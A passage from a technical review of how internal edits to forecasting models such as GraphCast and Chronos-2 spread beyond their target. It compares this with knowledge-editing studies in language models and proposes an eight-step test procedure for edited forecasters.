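Neither study of cyclone edits in GraphCast reports what amplification did to distant regions. The closest evidence is from Sonny, a smaller weather transformer. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) reports that strengthening a heatwave feature in Sonny warmed Europe by an average of 1.42 °C and left other regions almost unchanged. Pressure over Europe also changed. But Cheon edited the last full-width block and looked only 24 hours ahead, so the change had little chance to spread. The test covered five days of one heatwave and didn't measure whether the warmer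 forecasts were more accurate.

For ordinary days, Gu and Last report only that removing a vorticity feature added little to the global error in the six forecasts from 2020. They did not test amplification on such days. Their formula gives some protection because it changes only above-normal activation near a chosen storm. It gives much less protection when a weak cyclone stays weak. The same feature may be above normal there, so an α of 3 could turn a correct forecast into a false alarm.

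## What else changes when the intended forecast changes?

Gu and Last judged their amplified storms by central pressure alone, and most other studies of edited forecasters also focus on the intended change. An edit can have four kinds of effect beyond the intended change. The table's examples are for an edit that makes the city's forecast load rise faster.

| What else changes | Example | Evidence so far |
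|---|---|---|
| Other properties of the same forecast | The daily cycle becomes flatter | One detailed study, on simulated series |
| Other horizons | Tomorrow's forecast improves, but next month's is far too high | The same study |
| The forecast distribution | The 90% quantile rises twice as much as the median | Some average scores, very little on separate quantiles |
| Forecasts for unrelated series | River flow forecasts start to drift upwards | Benchmark averages for removed heads and layers, little for other edits |

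Lasting edits, such as removing heads or rewriting weights, pose the greatest risk to unrelated series. Bao and colleagues tested their pruned models across seven domains, but Achar's experiment used only one electricity dataset.

### Side effects within the edited forecast

The detailed study is an experiment in *Dynamical Parameters*. Yang and colleagues edited hidden states in 64 combinations of model, parameter and forecast horizon. They compared each result with an ideal edited forecast, which has the intended change and no other, on three properties:

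- Variance is how widely the forecast values spread around their average.
- First-difference energy adds up the squared steps from each value to the next, so a jagged forecast has more of it.
- Lag-one autocorrelation is high when values above the average tend to follow other values above the average.

The forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4 contain the same numbers, so both have a variance of 1.25. An edit that turned the first into the second would keep that variance but make the forecast rougher, raising its first-difference energy from 3 to 9 and lowering its lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.25 to −0.35.

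Each edit's non-target score is the largest of its three standardised deviations from the ideal forecast. The table gives medians. The projected edit starts from the correct answer, the deployed edit predicts the change from the hidden state, and the fixed edit pushes every series in the same average direction. As before, an unedited forecast would have a target error of 1.

| Edit | Target error | Non-target score | Change in CRPS | Change in coverage of the 50% interval |
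|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | 0.21 | 0.030 | −0.2% | −0.1 points |
| Deployed | 0.64 | 0.177 | 0.0% | −0.1 points |
| Fixed direction | 1.12 | 0.155 | +1.3% | −0.5 points |
| Random, equal size | 1.00 | 0.423 | +2.5% | −1.5 points |
| None, history changed | 1.10 | 0.325 | not reported | not reported |

The fixed edit has a slightly lower non-target score than the deployed edit, but it fails because its target error of 1.12 is higher than with no edit. The three properties also don't capture the direction or timing of a change. The forecast 4, 3, 2, 1 has the same variance, energy and autocorrelation as 1, 2, 3, 4, so an edit that reversed a trend could get a perfect non-target score.

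The random edit's score of 0.423 is harder to interpret, because its target error of 1.00 suggests that it hardly changed the shape of the forecast. If so, most of the score comes from the missing change rather than from damage. The ideal forecast includes the intended change, so a forecast without it will usually differ from the ideal in variance or roughness. The same may be true of part of the deployed edit's 0.177, since deployed edits typically fall short of the target. A non-target score for an unedited forecast would show how much of each score comes from the missing change, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

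### Longer forecasts

Non-target scores for the deployed, fixed and random edits generally rose with forecast length, while the projected edits had the lowest scores at every length. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing only one property is harder over a longer forecast.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this. A straight line with slope s has a variance of s²(H² − 1)/12 over H steps. Suppose an edit adds an unwanted drift of 1 megawatt per hour to a flat forecast. Over 16 hours, the drift has a variance of about 21, and the last value is 15 megawatts too high. Over 64 hours, the same drift has a variance of about 341, roughly 16 times as large, and the last value is 63 megawatts too high. Standardising the scores may remove some of this growth. In models that feed their own forecasts back in as input, an early error can also distort every later value.

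Yang and colleagues also looked for leakage between two parameters of forced diffusion, one of their simulated laws: the driving frequency and the diffusion time. Deployed edits to the frequency also moved the forecast as if the diffusion time had changed in the opposite direction, with a gain of −0.48. Projected edits, which do almost exactly what the editor asked, had a similar gain of −0.46. The correct responses to the two parameters overlap, so the gain doesn't measure how much an edit leaked.

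All of these tests used simulated series, and each edit acted only on the series it was meant for. The tests therefore provide no evidence about unrelated real series.

### Stable scores can hide changed quantiles

Yang and colleagues could check the forecast distribution only in Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, where they compared it with the one each model forecast from the changed history. For deployed edits, the median change in CRPS was zero and coverage (the share of outcomes inside an interval) barely changed, but the individual quantiles did not fully reproduce the response to the changed history.

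An interval can move without changing its coverage. Suppose tomorrow's load is equally likely to be any whole number from 401 to 500 megawatts. An interval from 426 to 475 contains half of these outcomes, and so does one from 441 to 490. But only 10 outcomes lie above the second interval, compared with 25 above the first. The 50% interval also doesn't show where the 95% quantile is, which a utility might use to decide how much reserve capacity to buy.

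CRPS averages over all quantiles, so an improvement at one can cancel out a worse forecast at another. In the earlier example, the outcome was 520 megawatts, and forecasts of 480, 500 and 530 for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles had pinball losses of 4, 10 and 1. If an edit changes the forecasts to 480, 510 and 580, the losses become 4, 5 and 6. Both sets add up to 15, so this rough CRPS stays the same even though the 90% quantile has risen by 50 megawatts.

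Yang and colleagues also extrapolated the quantile results, scaling up the changes from smaller edits linearly to estimate the effect of a full edit. If an edit at a tenth of full strength raises a quantile by 2 megawatts, they would estimate that the full edit raises it by 20. The real effect could be larger or smaller, and the quantiles might not all scale in the same way.

### Unrelated series, and why averages hide damage

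Few studies measure how changing a forecaster affects its accuracy on unrelated real series. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) reports such a measurement, though for retraining rather than an internal edit. The forecaster was fine-tuned on simulated systems that respond to an outside input. On five kinds of system, its error scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.50, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for Chronos-2. But on ordinary hourly series from the M4 competition, fine-tuning raised the median MASE from 0.69 to 0.89. When the training data also included an equal number of weekly M4 series, the median MASE still rose, to 0.97. Training examples meant to preserve a model's other abilities may therefore fail to preserve its accuracy on series recorded at a different frequency.

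In that case the median was enough to reveal the problem. If only a few series are affected, an average may not be. Suppose an edit doubles the error on one series out of 100 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. The geometric mean of the error ratios is

(2 × 1 × 1 × … × 1)^(1/100) = 2^(1/100) ≈ 1.007

The average error rises by only 0.7%, so the edit would pass a 1% limit like the one in heads@1pp. The error on that one series could rise 2.7-fold before the average reached the limit. If the edit also reduced the error on each of the other 99 series by 1%, the average would improve by 0.3%, even though the error on the one series had still doubled.

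Bao and colleagues report MASE on GIFT-Eval as a geometric mean, which is sensible for comparing models because no single dataset with enormous errors can dominate the result. For the same reason, it's poor at detecting rare damage. The error on one of the 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon could rise by a factor of about 2.6 without raising the mean by more than 1%, if the other errors stayed the same. Each combination can cover many series, so the error on a single series could rise even more.

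Counting the worst cases avoids this problem. *TS-Fault* (2026), a benchmark of faults in a forecaster's input rather than edits to the model, counts every test in which the error grows at least tenfold. All 884 such failures came from two kinds of "mechanism-level" fault, where a single model's error could rise by 100% or by 100,000%, depending on the settings. For the two kinds of "observation-level" fault, the median increases were only 3.7% and 0.1%.

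Average errors can also hide periods of poor forecasts within a series. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026), three unedited models forecast traffic speeds. The mean absolute error was 3 mph overall but reached 11 mph while traffic switched between free flow and congestion. The prediction intervals also became much less reliable during these switches. An edit that worsened forecasts only during the switches might leave the overall score nearly unchanged.

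### How researchers test edited language models

Researchers have studied specificity in language models for longer, and some of their early tests were too easy. In the standard CounterFact benchmark, an edit replaces a correct answer with a false one, and the test covers other subjects with the same correct answer. If an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, for example, the test could include prompts about other landmarks in Paris. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the false one.

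Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test harder by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt. After a mention of the Louvre, an edited GPT-2 continued "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The neighbourhood scores for GPT-J were:

| Model | Original test | With the edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
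| One layer fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The extra sentence also lowered the unedited model's score, so each edited model should be compared with the unedited one on the same test. ROME scored 0.04 below the unedited model in the original test and 0.30 below it in the harder one. MEMIT looked best in the original test, but fine-tuning had the smallest side effects in the harder one. An edit to a forecasting model could be tested in a similar way, on histories that contain whatever triggers the edit. The school's load would be a good test of an edit for growing series.

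Even a good set of prompts can miss changes if the score is too coarse. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3. The usual accuracy on prompts about neighbouring facts fell from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the edited model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 76.8% of these prompts. When they varied the strength of MEMIT's protection for other knowledge by a factor of 10,000, accuracy varied by at most 2.6 percentage points, while agreement with the original model ranged from 74% to 95%. They therefore recommend comparing an edited model with the original instead of with a list of correct answers.

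Forecasters need to compare the edited forecast with both the original forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is 500 megawatts and an edit moves the forecast from 490 to 510, the error is 10 megawatts both before and after, although the forecast has moved by 20. Forecasters can tell from the movement that the edit affected this series, but they need the errors to judge whether it did any harm.

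Some further changes are desirable. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome should also place it in Italy, just as a steeper load forecast should raise the forecast total for the month. Researchers call further changes ripple effects, whether or not they are wanted. The RippleEdits benchmark has four scores for consequences that should follow from an edit and two, preservation and relation specificity, for facts that should stay the same. In tests of diffusion language models, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a perfect 1.00 for preservation but between 0.51 and 0.73 for relation specificity, so testing preservation alone would miss the edits' side effects.

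*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing biology knowledge from Llama 3, using about 353,000 questions at increasing distances in meaning from the removed topics. All eight methods did the most damage near those topics and less further away. The pattern was almost the same in three other models, so it seems to depend mainly on the method.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) also describes effects far outside the expected neighbourhood. It predicts them from how much the model's internal representations of two facts overlap. These predictions correlated with the observed effects 62% better on average than those of an earlier measure, GradSim. In a forecasting model, a series' close neighbours may therefore include series from other industries. The model might represent the growing city more like a growing web service than like another city with a flat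 load.

### How much else moves after a component edit?

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured the side effects of edits in a language model the size of GPT-2 small. Oskin notes that any edit will take effect if it is strong enough and do no harm if it is weak enough, so a test has to take strength into account. In 360 edits, Oskin multiplied the activation of a single component by 2, 4 or 8, then measured how the model's scores changed for three groups of words. At a factor of 4, scores rose by 0.89 for words the component normally promotes and by 0.05 for words linked to other components, and fell by 0.02 for random words. Doubling the strength roughly doubled the intended effect and left the changes for the other two groups near zero.

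Oskin also used a spare unit in an MLP block to teach the model that one word should follow another. At a well-chosen strength, the edit moved the new word from 578th place to first after the trigger word. Elsewhere the word fell from 778th to 782nd, and the model's overall loss rose by 0.25%. Only 32% of such edits met a stricter standard, which required the word to reach the top ten after its trigger and gain nothing elsewhere, and the loss to rise by less than 10%.

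Each MLP block in Oskin's model has 3,072 units, so these edits are much finer than removing a head. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that larger components are less specific. They identified the components that five language models used for each of six tasks, removed each set in turn, and measured the

specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task when its own set is removed) − (average accuracy lost when another task's set is removed)

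When Li and Subramani removed the heads and MLP blocks they had found for one task, performance on the other tasks fell nearly as much as on that task. The gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they had found the components. For sets of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. They also removed random sets with the same number and types of components, because losing any part of a model can reduce its accuracy.

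### A test procedure for edited forecasters

The following procedure combines ideas from these studies. None of the forecasting studies discussed so far ran all eight tests. In each test, the engineer gives the same histories to the original and edited models, then records how far the forecast moved and how the error changed. The engineer should set acceptable limits before seeing the results.

1. Target cases. Use series with the fault that played no part in designing the edit, including mild and severe examples. Report the aligned gain alongside any side effects.

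2. Similar cases. Include series that resemble the target but need no correction, and choose some by how similar their hidden states are. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another kind of test. After edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text, it checks other passages that need the same words. If an edit stops a forecaster from copying its history, the engineer should test it on series that really do repeat.

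3. Unrelated domains. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the benchmark that Bao and colleagues used, is a convenient source. An engineer who tunes the edit on part of the benchmark should test it on the rest, and check whether the model's training data included any of it.

4. Long horizons. Score the first day, week and month separately. A single average over the month could hide an improvement on the first day and a growing error after it.

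5. Quantiles. Compare each quantile before and after the edit, and count how often the outcome falls below it. For the 90% quantile, this should happen about 90% of the time.

6. Worst-case series. Report how many series have errors that rise by 10%, double or grow tenfold, and look at the worst forecasts individually. The sample has to be large enough to contain them. If an edit harms one series in 100, a random sample of 100 series has a 37% chance of missing every harmed one. With 300 series, the chance is 5%.

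7. Equal-size random edits. Remove the same number and types of components at random, or make a random weight change of the same size. Random changes to hidden states may barely affect the forecast, as they seem to have done in *Dynamical Parameters*. A second set of random edits should therefore be strong enough to move the forecast as far as the real edit does.

8. Data from after the edit. Keep the original model running and compare both models on new outcomes, which neither the training nor the edit can have used. Comparing the edited model only with its own earlier scores would confuse a failing edit with a change in the data, and Lin and colleagues point out that streaming data often drift.

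A second edit requires repeating these tests, including those for the first edit. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that applies 100 edits to a language model in three orders and retests the earlier edits after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 changes. Using several orders shows whether the damage depends on the order of the edits.

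## Why do edits spread beyond their target?

An edit that raises the city's forecast can also raise the forecast for the school, where load is about to level off. This can happen because both forecasts use the same component, because the edit moves the network into states that did not occur in training, or because the model uses its own altered forecast as input. Knowing the cause helps an engineer choose a remedy. If the two forecasts share a head, editing something smaller than that head may help, but it won't stop a model from using its altered forecast as input.

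| Mechanism | Main evidence | Shown in edited forecasters? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours share components | Language models | Not measured |
| The located circuit is one of several | Language models | Not tested |
| Edited activations are unfamiliar | Language models | Only indirect or rough checks |
| The model feeds its forecasts back in | Time-series and weather models | Yes, in a few models |
| Rescaling enlarges the change | Time-series models | Only for changes to the input |

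### Components that serve several behaviours

When Li and Subramani removed the attention heads and MLP blocks that a language model used for one task, its performance on other tasks fell nearly as much, because the tasks shared many of these components. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every component and kept the top 10%. Each task's common set consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples. A typical example shared 88.6% or 78.4% of its components with its task's common set, depending on the scoring method. But with one of the methods, the common sets of two different tasks also shared, on average, 56% of all the components in either set.

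By contrast, removing one task's individual neurons mostly damaged that task, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with the common set. Editing a whole block therefore risks changing other behaviours, while editing neurons may miss the fault in the next example. For instance, neurons found using the city's January load might not matter in July.

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks, which made up 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B. Li and Subramani tried to avoid shared components by removing only those that belonged to one task and not another, but this usually damaged other tasks as much as the intended one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

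Nobody has repeated this experiment on a forecaster. But Kim and Kim found that a single MLP block in PatchTST made several properties of a series easier to read, so a forecaster's blocks probably serve several purposes too. *Dynamical Parameters* reports that, for simulated laws with several parameters, effective edits typically needed 1,024 or more shared directions at the first measured layer but only 8 at the last, so late edits to different properties may well use the same directions. However, Yang and colleagues estimated the directions separately for each parameter and did not measure the overlap.

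Two behaviours can also interfere inside one weight matrix if their keys overlap, as in the earlier ROME examples.

### The Circuit-Interference Law

If edits spread through shared components, the overlap between two circuits should predict how much editing one behaviour disturbs the other. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on rules of logic in the language model Qwen2.5-3B and called the result the Circuit-Interference Law.

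They first estimated how much each edge in the network contributes to applying a rule. Patching every edge separately would take too many runs, so they used a gradient instead:

effect of edge e ≈ ∇s · (v_corrupted − v_clean)

Here s is the log-probability of the right answer, v is the activation passing along the edge, and ∇s is how much s changes per unit of v, for small changes in v. Suppose s falls by 2 for each unit that v rises, and the corrupted input raises v by 0.3. The estimated effect is −0.6, so the edge has an importance of 0.6. Lei and colleagues averaged this over ten examples of each rule and kept the top 5% of edges as the rule's circuit.

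They then measured the distance between two circuits with edge weights w₁ and w₂:

distance = 1 − Σ min(w₁, w₂) / Σ max(w₁, w₂)

If three edges have weights of 4, 2 and 0 in one circuit and 2, 2 and 4 in the other, the smaller values sum to 4 and the larger ones to 10, so the distance is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. A second measure, called edit distance, adds up the differences between the weights and divides by the same 10. It always gives the same result as the first, because the difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The study's third measure is instead based on how much weight would have to move between edges, and how far, to turn one circuit into the other.

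Finally, they fine-tuned the model on one rule and measured interference as the absolute change in accuracy on another, so improvements also counted as interference. Greater distance was associated with less interference, and the correlation stayed negative across training budgets, random seeds and subsets of the data. But they plot the correlations without giving a coefficient in the text, so it's hard to judge how useful the prediction would be. "Law" and "proportional to overlap" are both strong descriptions of this result.

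The editing method, REdit, is meant to separate the circuits before the edit. It trains the model so that examples of the same rule have similar edge weights and examples of different rules have dissimilar ones. Extra terms in the training objective limit changes to existing predictions. The edit is then made with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. In the table, generality is the accuracy on other examples of the edited rule, and locality is the share of correct answers on other rules that stayed correct after the edit.

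| Method | Generality, easiest rules | Locality, easiest rules | Generality, hardest rules | Locality, hardest rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60.7% | – | 45.1% | – |
| LoRA | 63.8% | 84.9% | 50.1% | 92.3% |
| ROME | 67.8% | 89.8% | 51.5% | 94.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9% | 87.0% | 54.2% | 92.2% |
| REdit | 74.1% | 94.3% | 55.0% | 94.4% |

REdit helped most on the easiest rules. After the reshaping, circuits for different rules were further apart and interfered less, which is better evidence that overlap makes edits spread than a correlation in an unchanged model would be. Separation may not explain all of the improvement, though. When Lei and colleagues left out either of the two protective terms, locality on the easiest rules fell to about 90%, and they did not test those terms without the separation step. The reshaping also permanently changes the whole model, so a forecasting model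 would need testing after it was reshaped and before it was edited.

### One behaviour, many possible circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows that the same search for a behaviour's circuit can return quite different circuits, but predicting interference from circuits assumes that there is only one to find.

The task is close to context parroting in forecasters. A prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the same five words again, and the model must produce the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using five Pythia language models, five word sets (rare, common, two frequency bands in between, and a mix) and three fresh samples for each combination. Their algorithm removes an edge whenever doing so barely changes the output.

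In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same kind of words. Yet the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's test data. This can happen when a model has more than one route for the same information. For example, if heads A and B can each pass on the needed information, an algorithm that tries removing A first will succeed because B still works, and B then looks essential. If it starts with B, A looks essential instead. An engineer who edits only the head found in one extraction may leave another working route untouched.

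Edges can also look more specialised than they are because of the inputs used to find them. For example, some edges appeared only in circuits from rare words, so editing them seemed likely to affect only rare words. But when the researchers added such edges to a core shared by all the circuits, accuracy on other kinds of words rose 81% to 97% as much as on the kind where they had found the edges. Similarly, edges that appear only in a forecaster's circuit for steep trends might serve gentle trends just as well.

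A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a common looser test keeps every connection leaving a selected head or block. The shared core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the looser test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. Changing a head's output weights affects every later component that uses the head, so a circuit with a few narrow edges can make an edit to the whole head look much more precise than it is.

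A control experiment suggests that the method can find real differences between circuits. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and they found two distinct circuits using the same method. For the copying task, they recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that recur in most runs. In models with at least 160 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five word conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

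### Testing the law on trend, seasonality and level shifts

A matching experiment on a forecaster could use simulated series with a trend, a seasonal cycle or a sudden level shift. These three behaviours would give only three pairs, too few for a meaningful correlation. Using four slopes, four periods and four shift sizes would give 12 behaviours and 66 pairs, or 132 tests if the engineer edits each member of a pair in turn.

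1. Pair each series with a version that has the same noise but lacks the property. Use the difference to score every edge, with forecast error in place of the log-probability.
2. Extract each circuit several times from new series. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the same kind of words shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and circuits for different kinds shared 36.6%. Without repeats, random variation in the extraction could pass for a difference between trend and seasonality.
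3. Edit one behaviour at a time until each edit reaches the same aligned gain, such as 0.8. Otherwise, weak edits will look specific because they do very little.
4. Measure how far the forecasts for the other 11 behaviours move and whether their errors rise or fall. Then compare the movement with circuit distance.

The experiment would also need to control for how similar the desired forecasts are. A recent jump in load and a steep recent rise should both raise the forecast, so edits to these two behaviours might interfere even if their circuits had little in common. If this similarity predicted interference as well as circuit distance did, there would be little reason to extract circuits.

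*Dissecting Chronos* finds frequency features in the early layers of the Chronos encoder and change detection in the middle layers. The circuits for seasonality and level shifts might therefore overlap less than those for level shifts and trend. TimesFM-3 would be harder to study because it removes steep trends before the transformer runs, so a search inside the transformer would find almost no circuit for a steep trend, even if the model forecasts it well.

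### Activations the later layers have not met

Each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers produce during training. A large edit may create a combination of activations that never occurred in training, and later layers may then respond in ways unrelated to the intended change.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector to a language model's activations will almost surely produce a state that no prompt can produce. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so the exact states they produce have gaps between them, and even a tiny random shift will almost surely land in a gap. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the shift does any harm.

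*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural activations with edited ones for three common methods, including sparse autoencoders and patching along an average difference. The edited activations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other. The models often still behaved as intended, so unusual activations aren't necessarily damaging. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that damage grows with steering strength as activations move further from their usual range, but this steady increase in damage is an assumption of its model.

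*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes the language-model experiment closest to forecasting. The model's predictions followed a normal distribution with a mean of 300, and the researchers steered its activations in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the variance had become much too large, because the states for different means lie along a curve and a straight line between two of them leaves it. For example, if the states for 300, 500 and 700 were (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the midpoint of the line from the first to the last would be (0, 0), well away from the state for 500. Steering along the curve kept the variance about right. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found a similar advantage to following the curve in tasks such as counting forward from a day of the week.

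If a forecaster's states also lie on a curve, steering in a straight line could produce the right median load for the city but an interval that is much too wide. There is little direct evidence from forecasters. In SteerCast, steered states stayed within the usual range nearly as often as unsteered ones, but the changes made to them were very small.

When Yang and colleagues changed a parameter of the history in *Dynamical Parameters*, 99.6% of the energy (squared length) of the hidden state's movement was in directions that, to a first approximation, have no effect on the forecast. Their local edits exclude those directions by construction, so they move the state only in directions that account for less than 1% of the energy of a natural change. The edited state could still remain within the normal range, because the method searches for the smallest edit that works, but they did not test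 this.

An edit can also bring a model's activations closer to those produced by real weather data. In a forecast of Hurricane Ida, Gu and Last doubled a group of vorticity features at every step and measured the total activation of GraphCast's cyclone feature after 48 hours. The total rose by about 65%, to 190. When GraphCast received real weather data at each step instead of its own predictions, the total was 213. The comparison covers one feature in one storm, so other activations may have moved further from normal.

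### Forecasts that become inputs

Some forecasting models, including Chronos-Bolt, use their own earlier predictions as inputs. *Leaky-integrator reconstruction* (2026) also lists classical ARIMA models, DeepAR and TimesFM, though TimesFM-3 is an exception. Editing such a model changes each later prediction both directly and by changing the earlier predictions it is based on.

Suppose an edit adds 0.1 to every one-step forecast, and the model passes on 0.9 of any change in the previous value. The total shift d after k steps is

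d(k) = 0.9 · d(k−1) + 0.1

The first forecast shifts by 0.1. The second shifts by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, and the third by 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 = 0.271. After 24 steps the shift is 0.92, and it never exceeds 1. If the editor changes only the first step, the shift fades from 0.1 to 0.09 and then 0.081.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the coefficient. The repeated edit would shift step 24 by 2.4 if the coefficient were 1 and by about 4.5 if it were 1.05, and the shift would keep growing however long the forecast runs. An edit that looks harmless in a one-step test could therefore ruin a long forecast for one series and hardly affect another.

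Ordinary forecast errors accumulate in the same way. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) found that the more times a model read its own output, the more its error exceeded that of a run given the true values. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of foundation models, notes that errors can accumulate faster when a model predicts shorter blocks, because it must feed back more of them. A 720-step forecast takes 720 rounds at one step per round, but 12 at 64 steps per round.

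*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the underlying mismatch between training, where the model sees real histories, and forecasting, where it has to continue from its own estimates. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026) adds that if the history leaves out relevant information, training for the best next-step prediction may not determine how the model should behave over many steps. The same limitation probably applies to an edit tuned only on one-step errors.

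Feedback has already affected edits in forecasters. In SteerCast, the gap between steered and unsteered states widened over the forecast, and in GraphCast, amplifying a cyclone feature too much at every step produced an implausibly strong storm. Feedback may also partly explain why side effects grow over longer horizons.

Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's drift. They recorded how its layer-8 activations differed between runs on real weather data and runs on its own predictions. For each of seven storms, they then added the average difference from the other six to the forecast. The pressure error fell in five storms. Using a storm's own difference should have worked better, but it helped in only four, so they consider the test inconclusive.

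### How rescaling enlarges a change

A forecasting model that scales its input must reverse the scaling at the end, so the size of an edit's effect depends on the series. Suppose an edit adds 0.1 to the output in scaled units, and the model reverses the scaling by multiplying by the series' standard deviation. The forecast then rises by 10 megawatts for a city with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, but by only half a megawatt for a town with a standard deviation of 5.

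Chronos-2 also reverses an inverse hyperbolic sine transform, which can enlarge the change further. For the city, an extra 0.1 raises a forecast of 500 megawatts to 510, but raises an extreme forecast of 1,500 megawatts to about 1,605. The same internal shift could therefore move a high quantile much more than the median. This follows from the formula, but nobody has measured it in an edited model.

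Scaling and feedback can also combine. Suppose the edited forecast enters the history and the model recomputes its scaling, so the mean rises from 500 to 505 megawatts and the standard deviation from 100 to 110. With simple scaling, a peak of 1.5 scaled units rises from 650 to 670 megawatts, and a trough of −1.5 falls from 350 to 340. The daily cycle becomes larger even though the network's output in scaled units is the same.

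Yang and colleagues measured the role of scaling when they changed the slope of a history without editing the model. If u is the scaled history, f(u) the scaled forecast and σ the standard deviation, the change from history A to history B is

σ_A · [f(u_B) − f(u_A)] + (σ_B − σ_A) · f(u_B)

The first term is the change in the forecast's shape, and the second is the change in its scale. In Chronos-2, shape contributed 0.39 to the aligned gain and scale 0.53, so more than half of the correct response came from rescaling. In Timer-XL, scale contributed −0.77. This model tends to forecast a fall after a rise, and a steeper rise increases the standard deviation, which makes the predicted fall larger. For the steepest trends, Timer-XL's shape response was nearly correct at 0.93, but scale contributed −1.03 and cancelled it.

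### When edits stay contained

Many edits stay fairly narrow. On the hardest logic rules, even plain LoRA preserved 92.3% of the correct answers on other rules. Forecasting models can also represent some properties separately. When Yang and colleagues added a second tone to a series, the frequency of the first became only slightly harder to read in six of the nine models. Their projected edits also had very small side effects on the edited forecast, although making them requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

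Some spread is useful, too. If the winds had stayed the same when MacMillan and Ouellette strengthened Hurricane Ida, the edit would have been more contained but less realistic.

Spare routes can protect other forecasts. If an engineer removes a head that the school's forecast also uses, another head may already do the same job, or self-repair may make up for part of the loss. But the city's faulty forecast may also have spare routes, and then removing one head won't fix it. Removing those routes too would make the edit more likely to work, but would leave the school's forecast with fewer backups.
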